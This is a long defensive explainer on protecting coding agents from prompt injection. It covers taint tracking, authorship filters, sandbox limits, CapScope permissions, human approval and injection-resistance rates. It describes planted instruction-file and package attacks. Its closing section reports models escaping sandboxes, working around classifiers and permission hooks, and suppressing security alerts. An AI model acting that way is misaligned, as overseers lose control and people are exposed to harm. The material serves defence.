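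NeuroTaint's main results use GPT-4.1 mini as the agent. With Claude Opus 4.6, its F1 fell to 0.678 and its recall to 0.547. Part of the fall came from the stronger model sometimes refusing the attack before it reached a sink, which the benchmark still counted as a missed flow. The figures don't show how much of the fall was due to NeuroTaint itself.

FIDES can block a command before it runs, whereas NeuroTaint reports on it afterwards, too late to recover a leaked private file. NeuroTaint's audit takes about a quarter of a second per run, so a team could apply it to the overnight agent's log before merging the pull request. Cai and colleagues also had a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, review the alarms. It dismissed all 16 false alarms and kept 179 of the 187 correct ones.

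### Label explosion and the proposed remedies

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls taint spread "label explosion". FIDES delays it by hiding data from the planning model, but the problem returns whenever that model has to read an untrusted variable. The paper proposes three research directions.

One option is to replace yes-or-no labels with estimates of how much information an output carries about each input. The type labels in FIDES are a simple version of this because they set an upper limit on that information. But the amount of information can be a poor guide to harm, since a single bit is enough to decide whether an agent deletes a directory. The team therefore also has to consider what each possible value would cause.

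Another approach is to remove or alter inputs and measure how the agent's actions change. NeuroTaint's removal test approximates this with little compute. Rerunning the agent many times would give better evidence but take more compute, and an estimate based on past behaviour might not hold for an attack designed to evade it.

Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), whose work Costa and colleagues describe, use such estimates more cautiously. The Siddiqui method identifies the inputs that seem to have influenced a response, then has the model regenerate the response from those inputs alone. If the new context contains only trusted text, the model can't copy anything from the omitted text. A poor estimate would mainly make the answer less useful. A small implicit flow could remain, because the omitted text may have affected which inputs the method kept.

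The remaining proposal is to trace the influence inside the model, using research on how its internal parts produce an output. This might eventually provide a tracker with rules like those TaintCheck applied to machine instructions, but the paper presents it as an open problem.

Teams can also make deliberate exceptions. Endorsement lets a person or a policy treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose, and declassification permits the release of selected secret data. A team might endorse documentation that a known maintainer has signed. The paper warns that a signature establishes where text came from, not whether it is safe or correct. In Tenet's attack, for example, the false report really did come from Sentry's server.

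Choosing how finely to label the context is also difficult. The harness can label each message separately or record the website each passage came from, but a message from one service may still contain text from several writers, as Sentry's error reports do.

### Combining policy, approval and taint tracking

Taint tracking makes mistakes, so other defences against harmful actions matter. Aljumaily and colleagues tested several combinations of defences on 13 tasks with 12 tools, including email, file access and a shell. Their strictest monitor is ordinary software that allows only the actions each task needs and restricts where confidential data can go.

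The tests of this monitor used two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. The smaller model proposed the attacker's action in 64% of the attack runs, but the attack succeeded in only 1.3%. The larger one proposed it in 84%, and 7.7% succeeded. All the successes came from one task, in which the attacker made the agent write a false report. The monitor didn't prevent this because the agent was allowed to write the report, and the monitor checks permissions, not whether a report is true. With the larger model, this attack worked every time.

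They tested human approval and taint tracking only in simulation. The table shows the results when the simulated model always obeys the attacker and keeps asking for approval. They assigned harm scores from 0 to 10 by type of tool, and an action scoring 8 or more counts as severe.

| Defence | Runs with a severe action | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| Approval and taint tracking, no monitor | 100% | 10.00 |
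| The same, limited to one approval request per run | 17.3% | 2.25 |
| Strict monitor alone | 0% | 0.69 |
| Strict monitor, approval and taint tracking | 0% | 0.26 |

Approval fails without a monitor because the attacker can keep trying. If a reviewer catches 90% of harmful requests and never gets tired, the chance of missing at least one of 20 harmful requests is still 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Limiting the number of requests prevents these repeated attempts, but it may also stop a legitimate task that needs several approvals.

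The strict monitor already blocked the most severe actions, so requiring approval for only those actions didn't improve on it. The improvement came from requiring approval for less severe actions, such as writing a file, once the run was tainted. If taint tracking failed completely, average harm returned to 0.69, the same as with the monitor alone. With a weaker monitor, the same failure could let severe actions through. The simulation therefore supports using taint to decide when to ask a person for approval, with a separate control on the most severe actions.

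These figures depend on assumptions about how often people make mistakes and how often a taint mark survives. The simulation also assumes that 40% of harmless runs read untrusted data, which led to 0.57 approval requests per task. A coding agent on a public project would probably read untrusted data in nearly every run, so its users could face more requests and review them less carefully.

### Author labels in GitHub's agentic workflows

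GitHub already uses authorship labels in a product. Its agentic workflows run a coding agent on repository tasks such as sorting issues or proposing code changes, and GitHub lists Copilot, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and Pi as the available agents. The integrity filtering feature gives each item a level based on who wrote it and whether a maintainer has merged it. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* defines five levels.

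| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests and commits on the default branch |
| Approved | Content from owners, members and collaborators, and everything in a private repository |
| Unapproved | Content from contributors and first-time contributors |
| None | Content from anonymous users and first-time users with no history |
| Blocked | Content from users the project has blocked |

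The project sets a minimum level, and when the agent requests something from GitHub, a gateway removes any items below that level before they reach the model and logs the removal. GitHub's *Maintaining Repos with Agentic Workflows* says the filter applies automatically to every public repository. GitHub's *Example* of automated repository maintenance also skips some runs before the agent starts, depending on who triggered them.

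The level comes from GitHub's records, so the model doesn't have to infer who wrote a comment. This addresses the attacks in which a stranger's comment misled an agent into attributing advice to a maintainer. Codex's roles are less specific because they distinguish the user's request from a tool result but don't distinguish between issue authors.

If the login project set its minimum to "approved", the agent wouldn't see the stranger's bug report or any instruction planted in it. But the agent also couldn't fix the bug until a maintainer endorsed the report or described the problem in their own words. A maintainer who endorses an issue after reading its web page might miss hidden text, as IBM's test showed. A reader that passes on a few fixed fields would keep more of the report's useful information.

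The filter treats everything in private repositories as approved, so it wouldn't stop an insider like the contractor in the Azure DevOps example. It also covers only content the agent requests from GitHub, so the team has to label web pages, package code and test output by other means.

Integrity filtering controls what enters the context, but it doesn't follow that content through the model, which FIDES is meant to do. To control what the agent does next, GitHub's workflows keep secrets away from agents and check all proposed changes before applying them (*Under the hood*, 2026). According to InfoQ (2026), GitHub also logs network traffic, model interactions and tool use, and these logs could be a basis for future information-flow controls.

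## Choosing controls for the ranked sources and the actions they reach

GitHub's workflows filter what an agent reads and limit what it can do. The login project's maintainer runs an agent on a laptop with automatic approval on and has neither protection. The maintainer must decide what to add first.

Each control cuts a particular arrow on the workflow map.

| Arrow | Control that cuts it | Where the control runs |
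|---|---|---|
| Outsider's text → context | Issue reader or authorship filter | Harness or gateway |
| Context → tool call | Permissions fixed before the run, or human approval | Harness |
| Package registry → installation | Vetted package source | Package server |
| Running code → network | Limits on outgoing connections | Operating system or network proxy |
| Running code → files outside the project | Limits on writing | Operating system |
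| Running code → agent configuration | Ban on configuration changes | Operating system |
| Running code → secrets | Narrow, short-lived credentials | Service outside the sandbox |
| Pull request → shared code | Review before merging | Hosting site |

An agent can't fix a bug without running code, so the sandbox controls keep the arrow into the shell but reduce what the shell can reach. NVIDIA recommended controls for each autonomy level, but its sandbox guidance is more specific and includes three mandatory limits on running code.

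### The three mandatory sandbox controls

NVIDIA's first limit is on outgoing connections. The sandbox blocks them by default, except to the few addresses the team lists as necessary for the task. The packages in the PyCronos attack and in Tenet's test each needed a connection to be useful to an attacker. According to NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, attacks became slower and less reliable when a system enforced this limit well, because the red team had to work through the agent itself.

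Some leaks remain possible. NVIDIA's team still obtained credentials by persuading agents to reveal them in chat. A coding agent on a public project can similarly leak a secret by putting it in a pull request that anyone can read. An attacker can also use an allowed address. If the team allows all of GitHub, it also allows the attacker's repositories there.

NVIDIA also recommends sending domain name lookups only to trusted servers, because a lookup can carry data out. In 0DIN's test, the harmful command arrived through a lookup. A trusted server would still have returned it unless that server refused unfamiliar domains, but the limit on connections could have stopped the command from reaching the attacker's machine.

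The second limit blocks writes outside the workspace, the folder of the project the agent is working on. Some files elsewhere on a developer's machine run automatically, such as the settings a shell loads when a terminal opens, so an attacker who changes them can run code outside the sandbox. Altered Git settings could send private code to the wrong address. The workspace stays writable, so code planted there can still run when the developer runs the project without a sandbox.

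The third limit protects the agent's configuration files, including hooks, MCP settings, skills and instruction files, even inside the workspace. NVIDIA doesn't want users to be able to approve exceptions to this rule, so developers must edit these files by hand.

Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes an attack that this rule would have weakened. Forever Security, which sells protection against such attacks, found a planted AGENTS.md on a customer's computer. A website can save a file to the Downloads folder without the user's approval. When the researchers opened Codex in that folder and gave it any task, Codex changed its own settings, then installed the package named in the file. They report that Codex ran the harmful step in more than 90% of attempts, most of which used a harmless stand-in for the real package.

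The new settings applied to the whole computer, so every later Codex session ran the attacker's command. A ban on configuration changes would have blocked that step. It wouldn't have stopped the website from putting the planted file in the folder, and blocking the package installation would have needed a separate control.

In the login project, the ban also removes the arrow that the Codex test revealed from packages to instruction files. The ban must cover builds and tests as well as the agent's editing tool, and it must stop programs from creating new instruction files, such as AGENTS.override.md.

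### Why the operating system should enforce the limits

A harness can check a command only before it starts. Suppose the agent asks to run the tests, and one of the tests contains planted code.

```
checked by the harness:            run the tests       → allowed

checked by the operating system:   read project files  → allowed
                                   start a program     → allowed
                                   change a hook       → refused
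                                   contact a stranger  → refused
```

The harness checks only one request, which is routine. The operating system handles every attempt to open a file or make a connection, including attempts by programs that the tests start, so its limits apply however the planted code reaches those actions. Seatbelt, the sandbox built into macOS, works at this level.

Removing the shell tool would not achieve the same result. NVIDIA's team found that tools for reading and writing files often created unexpected ways to run code, because another program might later execute a file the agent had changed.

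NVIDIA recommends a tiered policy, which a team could write like this:

```
if the organisation has banned the action:           refuse
else if it changes agent configuration:              refuse
else if it reads or writes inside the workspace:     allow
else if the team has listed this operation:          allow
else:                                                ask a person
```

The order matters because a person can't override the first two rules. A developer in a hurry might approve a change to a shell's settings, but the organisation can make that approval impossible.

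Many products apply the sandbox only to shell commands. Hooks, local MCP servers and scripts in skills may run outside it, so NVIDIA recommends sandboxing the whole editor and everything it starts. It also recommends using a virtual machine, which has its own kernel (the core of an operating system). Code in a Docker container or under Seatbelt runs on the host's kernel, and a flaw in that kernel could let the code escape.

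A model may find such a flaw without an attacker's help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a sandbox vulnerability to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. NVIDIA also advises teams to discard sandboxes regularly, so that a successful attacker doesn't find passwords and code left over from earlier work.

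### Credentials and packages

An agent with a shell can read any credential in its environment. NVIDIA's team found credentials in repositories, command histories, settings files and environment variables. It advises starting the sandbox with no credentials and adding only those the task needs. Ideally, a credential broker, a separate service outside the agent's reach, issues a short-lived, single-purpose token.

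The login project's agent needs a credential only to push its branch and open the pull request. The harness could do both from outside the sandbox, and then the agent would need no project credentials. If an agent does need a token, limiting the token's permissions matters more than shortening its lifetime while the task is running, because planted code can use the token within seconds. A short lifetime helps after the task ends, if an attacker tries to reuse a stolen copy.

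The agent's own login is also a secret, and it can be exposed even if the project contains no passwords. In Forever Security's test of Claude Code, researchers planted a file with a proposed settings change that would send the agent's requests to their server. Claude made the change about half the time. Each request carried the user's login token, which the researchers used to take over the account without running any code on the machine.

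For packages, NVIDIA recommends installing only from validated repositories and blocking installation from arbitrary web addresses or version-control links. A team might keep its own package server with the versions it has reviewed. If a model invents a package name, the installation fails because the server has no such package. The network limit should allow only that server, because the agents that Bagmar and Saraf tested almost always missed instructions to use an untrusted server.

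Vetting takes time and can fail. According to Forever Security, the package named in the planted AGENTS.md belonged to a campaign that went unnoticed on the public npm registry for about two years. A reviewer who relied on the registry's reputation could have approved it. Installation and tests should therefore run inside the sandbox even when the package comes from the team's server.

### CapScope and permissions outside the conversation

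A sandbox usually gives an agent the same permissions throughout a task. A sandbox that lets the agent repair the login code also lets it edit that code when it should only be running tests. Bouras and colleagues built CapScope, a harness that gives each agent working on a task its own permissions.

CapScope stores each permission as a capability, a pair (e, φ) where e is a type of action (reading, writing or executing) and φ is a test of the action's details. A capability covers a proposed call with details a if the call's type is e and φ(a) is true. For example, a capability might allow writing to any file inside the `src` folder.

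The harness handles a task in four steps:

1. Before the agent reads any files, a separate model call receives the developer's request and a list of file names. It predicts which permissions the task will need.
2. Ordinary code checks the prediction and fixes it as the ceiling for the whole task.
3. When the main agent delegates part of the work, the harness gives the new agent only permissions that fall within the ceiling.
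4. Before every tool call, the harness checks the permissions of the agent making it and refuses any call they don't cover.

For step 3, a requested capability (e, φ′) falls within an existing one (e, φ) if every action that passes φ′ also passes φ. An agent can therefore narrow permission for the `src` folder to one file but can't widen it to the whole project.

The permissions are stored outside the model's context, so planted text can change which actions the model attempts but can't add a permission. In the attack that tried to replace a signing key, the agent running the tests would read the false notice but have no permission to edit source code, and another agent would make the repair. The first agent could still repeat the false notice in its report, so separating the two agents doesn't remove the taint.

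Bouras and colleagues compared four arrangements in 300 runs. They used five small Python repair tasks and planted instructions in a README, AGENTS.md, a skill, a source comment and the test output. The actions in these instructions resembled ordinary project work, such as running a local utility or writing to a project file.

| Permissions | Planted action ran | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
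| All the user's permissions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| One fixed policy against familiar dangers | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy written for each task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The fixed policy made almost no difference because its list of banned actions covered obvious dangers, such as reading private keys, but not the planted actions. The policy written for each task had to give every agent all the permissions that any of them needed. CapScope completed as many repairs as that policy, with far fewer successful attacks.

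CapScope's main drawback was speed, as it took more than twice as long on average as the unrestricted agent. Five runs that reached the 15-minute limit raised that mean. The median was 208 seconds. Part of the delay came from the model's response to refusals. The model proposed the planted action in 34 runs, and in 27 of those it tried more than once. A person watching could have stopped those runs sooner.

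Of CapScope's seven failed repairs, two failed because the initial prediction left out a permission the repair needed. In another two, the agent running the tests proposed the right edit, but the proposal never reached the agent that could make it. The other three passed their tests but ran out of time. Predicting permissions would probably be harder for a large refactoring or dependency change, and the experiment included neither. It also used only one model, qwen3.5-flash.

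All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md. Bouras and colleagues explain that planted text can influence how the main agent describes a subtask, leading it to delegate a permission the attacker wants. CapScope also can't control what the project's code does once a permitted test command starts it, so the operating-system sandbox is still just as necessary.

CapScope doesn't try to keep data confidential, but *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does. The agent writes its actions as short Scala programs, and the compiler rejects any program that could send data marked as secret to a file, the network or the agent's own context. In 131 trials with each of two models, no secrets appeared in the agent's output. Without this protection, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept the secrets safe in 98.5% of trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 91.6%.

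On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, MiniMax M2.5 solved slightly fewer with the Scala system (41.7%) than with ordinary tools (43.3%). However, the compiler can't check other programs that the agent starts, so those programs also need a sandbox.

### What human approval catches

A person approving commands can notice a problem that nobody thought to write a rule for. A developer who asked for a login fix would have good reason to refuse a command that opens a folder of tax records. Approval also works whether the command came from an attacker or from a mistake by the model.

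Developer approval works much less well when a normal command starts something harmful. To make an informed decision about a test run, a developer would have to read the test files and any package they load.

NVIDIA is also concerned about habituation, in which people who receive many requests begin to approve them without reading them. Odersky and colleagues agree that users tend to ignore confirmations. A high approval rate alone would not prove this, because if one request in 1,000 were harmful, a developer who refused every harmful one would still approve 99.9% of all requests. A better test would be to hide a few harmful requests among ordinary ones and count how many the developer refuses.

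NVIDIA says a harness should never store an approval, because an attacker could use it later. If a developer once allowed a legitimate change to the shell's settings, a stored approval might let planted code change them again. But asking every time means more requests, which worsens habituation. The tiered policy reduces this conflict by allowing routine work inside the workspace and asking only about unusual actions. Cursor's sandbox, which reduced how often agents stopped, helps in the same way.

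OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives some evidence that telling a model when to ask for approval can prevent harm. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplace applications with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. A confirmation policy required the model to get the user's approval before certain actions, such as making a purchase. The policy reduced unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newer model.

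These figures measure how the models behaved, not how carefully people read requests. The model also had to recognise when the policy applied. The harness should decide when it applies to the login project's most serious actions.

Some products use another model to approve commands. In July 2026, the AI Now Institute found that attackers could mislead this kind of automated approval, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

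### Current models' resistance to planted instructions

The newest models follow planted instructions much less often than earlier ones. OpenAI's card gives results for 1,810 attacks selected by the security-testing company Gray Swan, covering coding, computer use and other tools. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks.

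Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes a success rate for prompt injection against Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released that September, the newer model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test reported there, but is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. Mythos 5.1 was Anthropic's most robust model to date on the external benchmark, according to its system card. Anthropic has since released newer versions of Fable and Mythos, whose system card Zvi reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

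A team can't directly compare Astra's 8.5% with Opus 5's 2.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% in Anthropic's comparison and 27.0% in OpenAI's, so the two tests weren't equivalent. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that OpenAI's internal percentages measure attacks in a test environment, not the chance of a breach in ordinary use.

There is a good case for using the most resistant model available. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Stronger security prompts can also help. IT-Online's *When AI goes rogue, the right words matter* (2026) describes a study by Roshan and Nagesh in which they cut the success rate of single-message attacks on a coding agent from 19.48% to 2.60%. Attacks spread over several messages still succeeded 46.88% of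 the time, down from 75%.

But an attacker can make up for a low success rate by targeting many projects or trying repeatedly. If the 0.2% rate for Opus 5 applied to real projects, someone who planted instructions in 1,000 of them could expect about two successes. With fifteen independent attempts at 0.2%, the chance of at least one success would be about 3%, since 1 − 0.998¹⁵ ≈ 0.03. The reported rate for fifteen attempts is a little lower, at 2.0%, perhaps because the successes were concentrated in a few scenarios.

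Results also depend heavily on the attacker. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in one coding test. It also reports that in a later test of Opus 4.8, an attacker that adapted its approach succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, or 2.09% with extra safeguards. The tests were different, so the later model wasn't necessarily weaker.

Testing against more attacks doesn't guarantee better coverage. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, each on attacks collected by a different automated tool. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The copy trained on the larger collection did worse against unfamiliar attacks, which hijacked it in up to 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the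 other copy. The researchers think many attacks in the larger collection were rewordings of the same few tricks.

Their own training method kept the average success rate of standard attacks below 0.5%, but attackers who rewrote their text about 250 times succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks chosen as known weak spots.

Injection rates don't measure attacks like the one on PyCronos, where the harmful code ran during an ordinary installation, so the sandbox has to contain that code.

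### Harm that starts with the model

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. The models then gained access to Hugging Face's live systems.

An issue reader or an authorship filter can't prevent this kind of harm, because it can happen without an outsider planting anything. Controls at the sinks apply regardless of what caused the action. They can also fail, as the isolation did here, which is a reason to put several limits between an agent and anything valuable.

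Smaller incidents show where those limits should go. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. A team that restricts only the address given to such a tool could miss the final destination. A network limit can also check the connection to that destination.

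In November 2026, OpenAI disclosed an incident from 3 October in which a coding agent was given an ordinary instruction not to send Slack messages and applied it to automated security alerts as well. IT-Online reports that it directed another agent to suppress notifications to the security team. The misunderstanding would have done less harm if the alerts had run under a separate account that neither agent could change.

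A refusal also needs enforcement. In OpenAI's tests at the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the automatic reviewer's refusal in 5% of runs, while Astra never tried. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks, or starting subagents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. Even that low a rate is a reason to prevent the agent from changing its own permission checks.

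Controls at the sources are still useful because they can keep a false bug diagnosis away from the model, whereas a sandbox would let the agent act on the diagnosis as long as its actions stayed inside the project. They also reduce the number of attacks the other controls have to stop. But the team needs a separate control for each source, and these controls don't protect against a source the team has missed.

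Controls at the sinks also protect against sources the threat model missed, but they can't ensure that a permitted action is correct. An agent allowed to edit the login code can add a subtle back door to it, so the pull request still needs a careful reviewer, even if all the earlier steps ran in a virtual machine.

The login project's maintainer should begin by applying the three sandbox limits and removing credentials from the agent's environment, because these steps reduce the damage from every source. The maintainer should then add controls for individual sources in ranked order, starting with the issue. The following table assumes the three limits are in place and lists the most important additional controls for each source. The last row has no rank because the harm doesn't come from an outsider's text.

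| Rank | Source | Control at the source | Control at the sink | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Issue and comments | Reader that passes on only fixed fields | Permissions limited to the requested repair | An outsider steers the agent to a component with planted text |
| 2 | Packages new to the project | Vetted package server | Installation and tests in a sandbox without credentials | A harmful package passes review and enters the product |
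| 3 | Web documentation | Search limited to chosen sites | Approval for actions outside the sandbox's rules | False advice leads to insecure code |
| 4 | Repository code and test output | Review before merging | Separate agents for running tests and editing code | One agent passes planted text to another in its report |
| 5= | Instruction files | Comparison with the merged version before each run | Ban on creating or changing these files | A maintainer merges a harmful instruction |
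| 5= | Agent memory | Taint labels stored with each note | New sandbox and empty memory for sensitive tasks | A missed label makes a planted note look trusted |
| 5= | Tool descriptions | Review of each MCP server before connecting it | Only the tools and permissions the task needs | A reviewed server later changes its descriptions |
| – | The model's own mistakes | None | Virtual machine, and alerts the agent can't change | The agent misuses a permitted action or finds a sandbox flaw |
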